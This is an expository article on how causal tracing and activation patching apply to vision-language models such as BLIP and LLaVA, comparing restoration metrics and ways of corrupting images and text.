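# Causal tracing in vision-language models: where image and text information combine

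## The parts of a vision-language model and how causal tracing works

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text, usually a question, and produces text in reply. Causal tracing is a method for finding which of a network's internal states carry the information it uses to produce an answer. A researcher runs the model once on an intact input and once on a damaged one, copies internal states from the first run into the second, and checks whether this restores the right answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* for GPT-type language models, which take only text, and used it to argue that these models recall facts in a particular range of layers.

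To answer a question about an image, a vision-language model has to combine information from both somewhere inside the network, and its output alone doesn't show where. It is also unclear whether a model that recognises the Space Needle in a photograph recalls its city from the same layers as a model that reads the name. How much causal tracing can reveal about either question depends on how the image enters the network.

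### From pixels to an answer in BLIP and LLaVA

*Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, 2024) sorts vision-language models into two families. In the first, the language model's layers have an extra attention step that draws information from the image. In the second, a small module converts the image into vectors like those that represent words, and the language model takes them as additional input. BLIP, which Salesforce Research published in 2022, belongs to the first family and LLaVA to the second.

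A vision-language model might be given a photograph of a brown cow and the question "What is the color of the animal?" Palit, Pandey and colleagues used nearly the same example when they adapted causal tracing to BLIP in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Both models first pass the photograph through a vision encoder, a transformer network that cuts the picture into square patches and turns them into a sequence of vectors. BLIP's encoder uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 384 by 384 pixels gives 576 patches. One additional vector represents the whole image, for a total of 577 vectors.

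In BLIP these vectors stay outside the text sequence. The question's tokens (words or pieces of words, each represented by a vector) go into a separate twelve-layer network, the question encoder. Each layer has three steps, as Li, Li and colleagues (2022) describe in *BLIP*. In self-attention, every question token gathers information from the other question tokens. In cross-attention, it gathers information from the image's patch vectors. A feed-forward network, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then transforms each token's vector separately. The token "animal" can therefore gather information about the cow from the patches twelve times, and by the later layers its vector already contains a good deal of information about the image. An answer decoder then generates "brown" from the resulting question vectors. Its cross-attention uses these vectors and not the patches, so all its information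 about the image comes through the question encoder.

Liu, Li and colleagues built LLaVA-1.5 from a vision encoder, a connector and a language model called Vicuna (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The encoder comes from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. It takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and produces a grid of 24 by 24 patch vectors (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). The connector, a two-layer MLP that replaced the original LLaVA's single linear layer, converts these vectors into 576 visual tokens, which join the question's tokens in Vicuna's input sequence. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the vision encoder has 24 layers and the language model has 32 (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026).

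From that point on, the backbone treats the image as it treats text. Self-attention in these models is causal, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The image normally comes before the question, so the question's tokens can receive information about the cow, but the visual tokens receive nothing from the question. The last token of the prompt produces the prediction for the first token of the answer.

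A tracing experiment needs a single token whose probability reflects the model's answer. When asked for the color of a man's shirt, a LLaVA model may well begin its reply with "The man is wearing", and the probability of "The" gives no information about the shirt. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with the instruction "Answer the question using a single word or phrase" at the end of short-answer questions. This instruction puts the color in the first token, so tracing experiments need prompts like it or multiple-choice answers.

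LLaVA's training updates all of the language model's weights as the model learns to follow instructions about images, so the Vicuna inside LLaVA differs from the text-only Vicuna. If the two recall facts in different places, the cause could be the images, the retraining or both.

BLIP and LLaVA-1.5 are several years old, but newer models still use the LLaVA layout. *Script* (2025) describes InternVL2.5 as the same chain of vision transformer, MLP connector and language model, and LLaVA-NeXT increases the visual tokens to as many as 2,880 per image. LLaVA-1.5 also remains a standard subject of study. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports patching results for it alongside Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3.5-4B.

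### What a layer adds

Every position in a transformer carries a vector from layer to layer, and each layer adds something to it. The running sum is the residual stream. Meng and colleagues write the state of position $i$ after layer $l$ of a GPT model as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of self-attention and $m$ that of the MLP. Self-attention is the only one of the two that moves information between positions. The MLP works on one position at a time, so it can transform or enrich what has already arrived there but cannot fetch anything from elsewhere. LLaVA's backbone follows the same equation, with visual tokens in several hundred of the positions. *CRAFT* (2026) gives a version for medical vision-language models that splits $a$ into the separate contributions of its attention heads, the units that work in parallel within one attention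 step.

BLIP's question encoder needs one more term. Leaving out normalisation steps, its layers compute

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + c_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $c$ is whatever cross-attention brings in from the patch vectors. Those patch vectors are the same at every layer.

A researcher can copy the full state $h$, which holds everything a position has accumulated so far, or only one of the increments. This choice greatly changes the size of the effects.

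### Clean, corrupted and restored runs

Meng and colleagues illustrate the procedure with GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, which completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the clean run, they feed in the prompt and save every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle", before the first layer, which lowers the probability of "Seattle". (Images can be corrupted in several other ways, which give different results.) The third run starts from the same noisy input, but the researchers overwrite the hidden state at one chosen position and layer with its saved clean version and let the rest of the network compute as usual.

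Write $P$ for the probability of the correct answer in the clean run, $P_*$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}$ for its probability when the single state $h$ is clean and the input is still corrupted. Then

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*$$

$$\text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

The terms come from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the restoration score, which Palit and colleagues used for BLIP. A score of 0 means that restoring the state recovered none of the clean answer's lost probability, and a score of 1 means that it recovered all of it.

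Suppose a model gives "brown" a probability of 0.80 for the photograph of the cow and 0.10 once the image is corrupted. Restoring one site raises the probability to 0.45. The total effect is 0.70, the indirect effect is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35, and the restoration score is 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.5. Scores for different sites need not add up to 1, because a state in layer 10 and the state it feeds in layer 11 can hold the same information, which then counts fully toward both scores. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and they become erratic when the corruption barely changes the answer, because the denominator is close to zero.

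### What the method found in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues ran the procedure on 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted ones, and they report an average total effect of 18.6%.

Restoring a single hidden state recovered much of that in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, as expected, since the model computes its prediction from that state. The other was the last token of the subject (such as "Needle") in the middle of the network, where the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7% in layer 15, just under half of the total effect. By this layer, a single vector holds a large share of what the model needs to answer, so restoring it helps even though the vectors that feed into it in the corrupted run are mostly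 noise.

Meng and colleagues then restored only the increments, meaning the outputs of the MLP or attention layers. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs gave an average indirect effect of up to 6.6%, against 1.6% for attention outputs. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more. To test whether the MLPs were necessary, they froze the MLP outputs at the subject token at their corrupted values and restored hidden states again. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while the effect of states in higher layers depended little on the frozen MLPs. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this difference between layers. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add properties the model has memorised about it, and that attention in later layers copies this information to the last token. They then tested this idea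 by rewriting a fact in a single MLP, a technique known as ROME.

Individual cases varied a fair amount around the averages. The decisive token was "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric". GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) showed a similar pattern overall, but attention in the first layers at the subject token stood out more than in GPT-2 XL.

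The MLP and attention figures also come from a different kind of intervention than the 8.7%. Restoring the MLP output of a single layer had a negligible effect in most cases, so Meng and colleagues restored ten consecutive layers at once and plotted the result at the middle of the window. To test how this affects the curve, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored the MLPs of GPT-2 XL one layer at a time, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sums with the effect of restoring the same layers together. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum. To explain the difference, they suggest that a window keeps corrupted information from flowing back in between the restored layers, and that several layers may together carry out a computation that none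 of them performs alone. A peak from a ten-layer window is therefore evidence about those ten layers jointly, not about the middle layer in particular.

Zhang and Nanda therefore advise starting with single layers and using windows only where the single-layer effects are small. The choice seems to matter little in at least one current vision-language model. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow* found the same pattern for the text tokens of Qwen3-VL-4B with single layers and with windows of three layers. Windows should matter most for increments, because a full hidden state already contains what all the earlier layers added.

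### Probability or logit difference

The effects so far are differences in probability, and the main alternative measure is the logit difference. Logits are the raw scores a model gives possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. The logit difference is the correct answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer, such as "brown" minus "white". The restoration score is calculated the same way with either measure.

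To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the model divides all its probability between "brown" and "white", so the logit difference is the logarithm of the odds. The table adds a second, weaker site B to the example above.

| Run | Probability of "brown" | Restoration score | Logit difference | Restoration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 1 | 1.39 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0.10 | 0 | −2.20 | 0 |
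| Site A restored | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.56 |
| Site B restored | 0.20 | 0.14 | −1.39 | 0.23 |

Site A looks about three and a half times as important as site B by probability but about two and a half times by logit difference, even though the model is the same. The curve relating probability to logits is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so the same change in a logit can have a small or large effect on probability depending on where it starts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. They trust the logit difference more because components add to the residual stream, and logits change roughly in proportion to those additions.

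Probability's second weakness is that it cannot fall below zero. If the corruption has already pushed the correct answer's probability close to zero, a component that works against that answer can barely lower it further. Zhang and Nanda found such a case in a task where GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted runs. Using the logit difference, they detected an attention head that lowers the model's performance, but they did not detect it using probability.

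The choice of metric even accounts for some of the sharp focus on the last subject token, the best-known part of the GPT result. Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts to GPT-2 XL by swapping one name for another, then compared restoring MLPs at the last subject token with restoring them at the middle subject tokens. Restoring them at the last token had 4.33 times the effect when they measured probability, but 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference.

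The logit difference can mislead too, because it can rise when a patch restores nothing. In a corrupted run, the wrong answer often has a much higher logit than the right one, and a patch that merely disrupts the computation will narrow that gap. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the two answers separately to rule this out. The metric also requires a specific wrong answer. A second photograph, of a white cow, provides one, but an image made of noise does not.

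### Patching in the opposite direction

Causal tracing puts clean states into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. Researchers can also put corrupted states into a clean run to see which ones spoil the answer, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. They stress that the two methods are not symmetric. Denoising tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the answer, while noising tests whether it is necessary for keeping it.

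Denoising and noising give different results when information is redundant or has to be combined. In the redundant case, the color of the cow might be present by some middle layer in both the visual tokens and the question's tokens, and the last token can take it from either. Restoring either group in a corrupted run brings "brown" back, so denoising identifies both as important. Damaging either group in a clean run leaves the answer unchanged because the other still supplies the color, so noising identifies neither. In the combined case, the last token might need the location of the animal from one group of tokens and the colors in the scene from another. Denoising then misses both groups because restoring only one doesn't recover the answer, while noising identifies both because damaging either one breaks it. A study that patches in only one direction can therefore miss parts of the mechanism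 in one of these two cases.

In denoising, a clean state copied in at layer 15 already reflects what the earlier layers computed in the clean run. A large indirect effect therefore shows that the information has reached that position by that layer, but not that the model computed it there.

### Restoring a whole layer

A ten-token prompt in GPT-2 XL gives 480 hidden states to test one by one. LLaVA-1.5-7B has about 19,000 for each image and question, because it processes 576 visual tokens and a couple of dozen text tokens through 32 layers. Restoring a single patch vector is also unlikely to have much effect while hundreds of others remain corrupted. Researchers therefore tend to restore tokens in groups, such as all the visual tokens at one layer. Restoring every position at one layer, the largest possible group, is useless in a LLaVA-type model.

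In the residual stream of LLaVA's backbone, the states after layer $l+1$ depend only on the states after layer $l$ and on fixed weights, and the image enters only once, before the first layer. If a researcher restores all positions at layer $l$, every layer above it receives the same input as in the clean run and produces the same output. The model therefore gives the clean answer whichever layer is restored, so a sweep through the layers gives a restoration score of 1 everywhere and can't single out any layer.

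*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), a study of images that conflict with a model's expectations, replaced the states at all token positions of a layer, which shifted 60 to 84% of outputs. If the replacement is complete, this percentage reflects how the two original runs answered and would be the same at another layer. Patching can show where the information is only if it replaces the states at some positions and leaves the others unchanged.

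The next step is to split the positions into two groups, image and text. The same reasoning determines part of the result in advance. When only the image is corrupted, the text tokens enter the first layer unchanged, so restoring them there has no effect, while restoring the visual tokens recovers everything. At the last layer, the effects are reversed, because the prediction comes from the last token, which is a text token. Every model of this type must therefore show a shift from image to text somewhere in between, and the useful evidence is the layer at which the shift happens and how abrupt it is.

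Splitting the tokens into image and text groups also links the two directions of patching. Patching one layer's corrupted image tokens into a clean run gives that layer corrupted image states and clean text states. Patching the clean text tokens into a corrupted run at the same layer gives the same combination, so the output must be the same. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this equality to interpret the offset between the text curve and the image curve as a band of redundancy, the layers at which the answer can be recovered from either group.

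None of this applies to BLIP, where the states after layer $l+1$ depend on both the states after layer $l$ and the patch vectors, which stay corrupted throughout the restored run. If a researcher restores every question token at layer 3, layers 4 to 11 still attend to the corrupted image and mix it back in. The score for restoring a whole layer therefore falls short of 1 by the amount of harm the later layers do. The only exception is the question encoder's last layer, because nothing after it reads the image and the answer decoder receives exactly the question vectors of the clean run. To get LLaVA's result at an earlier layer, a researcher would also have to restore the cross-attention outputs of all the later layers.

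A whole-layer sweep in BLIP therefore measures how much the model still takes from the image after the restored layer. Late layers have an advantage because the model reads the corrupted image fewer times after them. The same caution applies to a LLaVA-type model altered to receive visual features at several depths, as *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* alters LLaVA-1.5. In such a model, restoring a full layer before the last point where visual features enter no longer guarantees the clean answer.

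## Corrupting the image and corrupting the text

Causal tracing compares two runs of a model, so it can only locate information that differs between them. Suppose the clean run uses the photograph of the brown cow and the corrupted run uses a similar photograph of a white one. Both photographs show a cow, so restoring clean states can bring back only the color. If the corrupted run uses noise instead, restoring clean states can bring back the animal, its surroundings and its color, and a site may score well for carrying any of them. The choice of corruption therefore determines what can be traced, and images can be corrupted in many more ways than text.

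### A few words against hundreds of patches

Basu and colleagues point out that corrupting a text subject usually means adding noise to fewer than five tokens. An image takes up 576 visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and 729 in multimodal Phi-2, a smaller model with the same layout. Many of these tokens carry overlapping information. If brown fur fills fifty patches, corrupting ten of them changes little, because the model can still get the color from the other forty. The researcher has to corrupt nearly all of the patches before the model can no longer answer correctly.

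Restoring a single token then achieves very little. If the last token of the prompt drew evenly on every token in the corrupted span, one restored token would supply a third of what it reads from a span of three tokens, but less than 0.2% from a span of 576 visual tokens, and the rest would be noise. Real attention is never this even, but the difference in scale is large. An image also may not have a single token that collects its information, as the last subject token does in GPT-2 XL. This spread of information also affects attempts to steer a model. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* adds its steering vector at every token position because hundreds of image tokens share the visual information.

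### Noise on BLIP's patch vectors

Palit and colleagues corrupted the image after BLIP's vision encoder had processed it. For each image they drew one sample of noise $\epsilon$ from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation $\nu$. They multiplied all 577 patch vectors by it and passed the result to the question encoder:

$$e_i^* = \epsilon \, e_i, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(1, \nu)$$

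Meng and colleagues had instead added noise centered on zero, which pushes each vector in a random direction. If $\epsilon$ is a single number, as the description suggests, multiplying by it makes every patch vector longer or shorter by the same factor, and a negative $\epsilon$ also reverses the vector. The differences between patches stay in proportion, so the layout of the picture remains, though its scale is distorted. The damage occurs in the question encoder, where cross-attention compares each question token with each patch vector. Stretched or reversed vectors make those comparisons far too strong or make them favor the wrong patches.

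At $\nu = 0.1$, $\epsilon$ falls between 0.8 and 1.2 about 95% of the time, so BLIP receives nearly the original image. At $\nu = 5$, the 95% range is roughly −9 to 11. Palit and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 30 on 200 questions, with ten runs for each, and averaged the restoration score over all layers and tokens. The average fell as the noise grew, flattened out at very large values and dropped below zero at a few settings. They chose 5 because weaker noise could make patching trivial and stronger noise could make restoration impossible. They could not explain why stronger noise did not always reduce performance further, or why parts of BLIP differed in their sensitivity to it.

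The overall height of their scores therefore depends on a setting they chose by looking at those scores. The ranking of the layers might depend less on this setting, but the sweep cannot confirm this because it averages over the layers. Traces at $\nu = 1$ and $\nu = 15$ would have been a useful check.

### Noise on LLaVA's visual tokens

Basu and colleagues tried the standard method on LLaVA before developing their own. They added Gaussian noise to all the visual tokens and to the question words that refer to the image, such as "this director". Then they restored the outputs of MLP or attention layers. Restoring them had no noticeable effect at any site, even with ten layers restored at once. They concluded that so much noise makes it difficult to return the model to its clean state.

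Later work had more success with noise. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applied it to five models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3-8B and a later LLaVA. Every visual token received noise with a standard deviation three times that of the clean tokens. Accuracy fell to chance, but restoring a single attention or MLP layer produced measurable effects in all five models.

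Several differences between the experiments could explain the contrast. Liu, Zhong and colleagues asked whether a given object is in the picture, so the model only had to choose between "yes" and "no", and a small effect can change that choice. Basu and colleagues asked for the names of cities or films, whose probability can fall close to zero. They also measured probability, which a small effect barely changes when it starts near zero, while Liu, Zhong and colleagues measured the logit difference. Liu, Zhong and colleagues also left the words of the question intact. The traces in LLaVA disappeared under one set-up, which doesn't show that noise on visual tokens always prevents restoration.

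### What noise does inside a text-only model

A measurable effect can still mislead if the noise has changed how the model works. Zhang and Nanda tested this in text-only models by comparing noise with symmetric token replacement, which swaps the key words for similar ones with the same number of tokens. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in", which is also an ordinary prompt but has a different answer, Rome.

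Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL at the last subject token, five layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with replacement, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. They say they are not claiming that the noise results are illusory or inflated, and in some arithmetic tasks with GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peak.

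Zhang and Nanda's best evidence about the cause comes from GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had identified a few attention heads, called name movers, that attend from the last token to the correct name and copy it. On clean prompts, these heads placed on average 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", the heads kept working and switched to "John". When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other.

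Zhang and Nanda then restored an earlier group of heads whose output largely determines where the name movers attend. This recovered all of the lost logit difference with replacement (a score of 1.04), but only about half with noise (0.49). Noise had removed the information and also disrupted the heads that would have used it, so a site that carries the right information can score low because later parts of the model no longer respond normally.

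Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens with comparable ones wherever possible, and accept noise where no comparable tokens exist. They tested only text models of up to 6 billion parameters, but the case against noise should be at least as strong when the noise covers hundreds of visual tokens.

They also found that the results depend on which words are corrupted. When they corrupted the second "John", they missed most of the name movers, but when they changed the first two names, they found all three with almost every technique. A vision-language model gives the researcher more options, because they can corrupt the image, the question or one phrase in the question.

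### Changing the question and keeping the image

Basu and colleagues turned to the question after noise had failed. Their method, MultimodalCausalTrace, works as follows for a photograph of the Space Needle:

1. In the clean run, the question is "Which city is this building located in?", and the researchers record the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they keep the photograph and replace "this building" with "Taj Mahal". The model can now answer without the image, and the probability of "Seattle" should be low.
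3. They copy MLP or attention outputs from the clean run into the corrupted run and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" rises.

Changing a phrase in the question removes the link between the question and the image but leaves the image untouched. In a LLaVA-type model, the visual tokens receive no information from the question, so their states are identical in the clean and corrupted runs at every layer. Restoring them therefore changes nothing, and their indirect effect is zero however important they are. The method can only measure effects at the changed phrase and the tokens after it.

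The replacement "Taj Mahal" also introduces a competing city, so the model may assign a fairly high probability to "Agra" when the researchers try to restore "Seattle". A site can then score well either because it brings in information from the photograph or because it removes the competing landmark. A phrase such as "that tower over there" would not introduce another landmark, but it would still refer to the image, so the probability of "Seattle" would hardly fall.

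*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) adapts symmetric token replacement to multiple-choice questions about images. For a question such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?", it replaces both options with incorrect ones from another question, matching the number of tokens. The image still shows a happy person, but "happy" is no longer an option. Restoring clean states at the position of "happy" brings back both the word and any information the model had computed by comparing it with the image. A strong effect in an early layer may therefore reflect little more than the return of the missing word.

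A third way to change the text is to keep the subject and vary only the instruction. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), both runs use the same picture of an object in an unusual color. The instruction in one run is to answer from the image, and in the other to answer from prior knowledge. Since the image is the same, patching between the runs at the last token targets the components that determine which source the model uses.

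### Pairs of photographs

The visual counterpart of token replacement is to swap the image for one that differs in one respect. Golovanevsky and colleagues call the two images a semantic image pair, and they took their pairs from three existing datasets. SVO-Probes labels photographs by subject, verb and object, so a puppy lying on grass can be paired with a goat lying on grass. MIT-States labels objects by their condition, such as a modern or an ancient building. The third dataset contains small grayscale photographs of faces showing seven emotions.

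In the puppy and goat example, both runs use the same question, which offers both animals as options. The researchers copy a state from the puppy run into the goat run and measure how far the answer moves toward "puppy". The corrupted run is a normal run on a normal photograph, and its wrong answer, "goat", is specific enough to use in the logit difference.

Golovanevsky and colleagues then compared three ways of corrupting the image in BLIP: noise in the style of Palit and colleagues, semantic pairs from SVO-Probes, and pairs they made with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. To make these last pairs, they masked part of the original photograph and had the generator fill it with a different subject, action or object, so a man sitting on sand might become a man sitting on a chair. With noise, restoring MLP outputs had a marked effect only at the end of the question encoder. With semantic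 pairs, the middle layers stood out, and the Stable Diffusion edits gave very similar heatmaps. Restoring self-attention had its greatest effect at the correct option's token with semantic pairs, but not with noise. They report the same contrast between noise and pairs for the MLPs in LLaVA.

The noise result agrees with Palit and colleagues' map of BLIP, in which only the last layer of the question encoder mattered much. This may be because BLIP uses the image repeatedly, so the layers after a restored one take in the corrupted image again. That favors late layers under any corruption, but noise may make the effect stronger. A replacement image of a goat adds only ordinary evidence for a goat, while patch vectors that are several times too large may overwhelm the restored information. Restoration would then work only at the last layer, regardless of which layer mattered in the clean run.

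### Whether the middle layers prove the pairs right

Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that semantic pairs are more reliable, partly because tracing with them identifies middle-layer MLPs, as earlier studies of text-only models did. This argument has two weaknesses.

One weakness is that the result they cite from Meng and colleagues came from Gaussian noise. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with token replacement, the text equivalent of semantic pairs, the peak in the middle layers largely disappeared. Agreement with the original peak is therefore questionable support for a method meant to replace noise. The other weakness is that tracing is supposed to test whether vision-language models use the same layers as text-only models. If a method counts as reliable when it finds the middle layers, it can't provide independent evidence that those layers matter. There is also no strong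 reason to expect the middle of BLIP's question encoder, which receives image information in every layer, to match the middle of a text-only model four times as deep.

Golovanevsky and colleagues also point out that semantic pairs and token replacement produce similar patterns within the same model. This comparison doesn't rely on a result from GPT-2 XL, but semantic pairs remove the animal in the picture and token replacement removes the animal's name from the question, so a correct method could have produced different patterns.

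The match between photograph pairs and Stable Diffusion edits is more convincing. Two photographs differ in many small ways, while an edited photograph keeps much of the original, so the two kinds of pairs have different flaws. If both point to the same layers, odd backgrounds in SVO-Probes probably didn't cause the result. The general case for pairs also doesn't depend on which layers turn out to matter, since pairs give the model the kind of input it was trained on. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* adds that a corrupted input can make a model fall back on a route it does not normally use. A stronger test of any corruption would use a model whose working layers researchers already know, but none of these comparisons did.

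### Editing one attribute, object or relation

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, object that the image pairs in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* can change the background or the main object along with the intended feature. They instead edit only the region of the original photograph that the question asks about. For the question "Is the sofa red?", GPT-4o first rewrites the question with another color, using a few examples from the researchers. The dataset's annotations or an object detector then locate the sofa. A segmentation tool, SAM, traces its outline, and an editing tool, PowerPaint, repaints it. For other questions, the edit replaces an object or changes a relation, such as from a person riding a horse to a person feeding it.

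Wang and colleagues inspected the edits and discarded about 10%, because the tool had changed something outside the region or failed to make the change. They then kept only questions that the model answered correctly for the original image and differently for the edited one.

To check how much each corruption changes an image, they used CLIP, the vision encoder in LLaVA, to compute the cosine similarity between the overall image vectors of the original and corrupted versions. A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The table shows some of the average similarities for questions about colors, indoor objects and actions.

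| Corruption | Color | Indoor objects | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local edit | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Weak Gaussian noise (intensity 10) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Strong Gaussian noise (intensity 80) | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Masking | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Redrawing the whole image with Stable Diffusion | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The local edits score best in every column, with weak noise close behind. Similarity measures how little an image has changed overall, so a corruption too weak to alter the answer would also score well. The local edits are useful because they change the answer while barely changing the overall vector. The low scores for Stable Diffusion do not apply directly to the edits of Golovanevsky and colleagues, who repainted masked parts of a photograph rather than redrawing all of it.

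Even a precise image edit affects visual tokens outside the edited region. In a CLIP-type encoder, every patch can gather information from every other patch, so repainting a sofa slightly changes the vectors for the wall and the floor. This probably helps explain a result in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), which uses pairs of images with a marked edit region to study how models judge safety. Patching only the visual tokens over that region substantially shifted the verdict in the early layers, but generally with a score below 1. Patching all the visual tokens at the first layer would necessarily give a score of 1, so the shortfall is the part of the change that the region's tokens do not carry on their own.

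### Blank, shuffled and mirrored images

A blank image removes everything the picture showed, so the model has to answer from the question alone. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) defines a blank image as a uniform gray at the average value of each color channel. The study changes the image and observes the answer without patching, but its conditions are a useful guide to what each change preserves. Shuffling 32-by-32-pixel squares keeps local texture but destroys the overall composition. A "hard negative" is a real image that CLIP rates as similar but that has a different correct answer, like one half of a semantic pair. Omitting the image gives a text-only baseline.

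For patching, a blank image is more practical than no image because it produces visual tokens in the same positions as the photograph. But the blank image can itself affect the answer. Asked for the color of the animal, a model given a gray rectangle may answer "gray". It may also answer "brown" because many animals are brown. If the animal in the photograph was brown, the answer then hardly changes and patching has nothing to restore. A text-only baseline shows how often a model answers correctly without the image. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow* reports that Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on questions about objects in natural photographs was 97.9% with the image and 9.6% without it. On questions about spatial relations, it was 85.1% with the image and 26.4% without it.

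Mirroring a photograph removes much less from it. The same study mirrors natural images left to right for questions about which side an object is on. This changes the correct answer from "left" to "right" but keeps the same objects, colors and lighting, and the background changes only in position. An image and its mirrored copy therefore make an unusually clean pair for spatial questions, but are useless for most others.

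Flipping an image left to right moves every object in it, and also reverses lettering and the direction people face. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) separates position from content by leaving the pixels in place and changing only the codes that mark each patch's position. In a grid $W$ patches wide, column $w$ receives the code of column $W - 1 - w$. The researchers make this change in either the vision encoder or the language backbone and compare the answers with those for a real flip. As a control, they mirror the horizontal codes for questions about up and down, which should change few answers. They note that mirroring the codes does not fully reproduce a real flip.

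### Matching tokens, backgrounds and correct answers

Copying states from one run to another requires each state to have a matching position in the other run. LLaVA-1.5 always produces the same number of visual tokens, so any two photographs work. Qwen2.5-VL and other models with dynamic resolution produce more tokens for larger images, so the sequences for two photographs of different sizes can differ in length. The extra visual tokens then have no counterpart in the other run, and every word of the question moves to a different position. Grids of 20 by 30 and 30 by 20 patches have the same total of 600, but most positions in the sequence still refer to different places in the picture. The simplest remedy is to resize or crop both images to the same height and width before the model processes them. Flips and local edits normally keep the original dimensions, and a blank image can be created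 at the same size.

Matching the tokens does not control for differences in the scene. SVO-Probes ensures that both labels contain "lying" and "grass", but one photograph may show a lawn and the other a hillside. Golovanevsky and colleagues accept this variation because, they argue, vision encoders can recognise objects against many backgrounds. But a model that recognises a goat on a lawn can still treat a hillside as extra evidence for a goat. The influence of backgrounds should largely cancel out over hundreds of pairs if they vary at random, but if goats usually stand on hillsides and puppies on lawns, some of the restored effect will come from the landscape. Generated images avoid this problem but introduce other errors, such as hands with extra fingers.

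Researchers also have to decide which questions to keep. Restoring a correct answer makes sense only if the model gave one before the input was corrupted, so they drop the questions it got wrong, which can be most of a dataset. BLIP correctly answered 16.1% of the questions from SVO-Probes, 44.6% of those from MIT-States and 66.1% of those about faces. Golovanevsky and colleagues required an exact match, including capitalisation and verb forms, so some answers may have been marked wrong only because of their wording. They traced 500 correctly answered questions from each dataset. Palit and colleagues had encountered a similar problem with counting questions, on which BLIP scored 3.27%, largely because it wrote numbers as digits. They used only questions about color, on which it scored 80.23%.

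*Pathways of Visual Information Flow* applies a stricter filter and keeps a pair only if the model answers correctly for both images. The state copied from the second run therefore also comes from a correct answer, but the results describe only cases the model handles well. Liu, Zhong and colleagues kept the failures too. In all five models, restoring the components they associate with using the image pushed the answer toward the truth on average when the model had been right. When the model had wrongly reported an object, restoring the same components pushed the answer away from the truth, an effect that a study of only correct answers would have missed.

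### Which question each corruption can answer

The most useful comparison for finding where image and text information combine keeps the question fixed and changes one visible feature that determines the answer. Questions that require recalling a fact are harder to test this way. Replacing a photograph of the Space Needle with one of the Taj Mahal changes both the building the model has to recognise and the city it has to recall, so a high score may reflect either step. Asking two questions about the same pair of images, one for the building's name and one for its city, would help to separate the two steps.

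| Corruption | What both runs share | Question that restoring can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on all visual tokens | The question | Which sites can bring back any useful image content when the rest of the model receives abnormal input? |
| Blank image | The question | Which sites carry what the image adds to a guess from the question alone? |
| New referring phrase | The image | Where do the question's tokens take up the thing that the phrase points to? |
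| Replaced answer options | The image | Where does the model use the wording of the correct option? |
| New instruction | The image and the object in question | Which components choose between the image and stored knowledge? |
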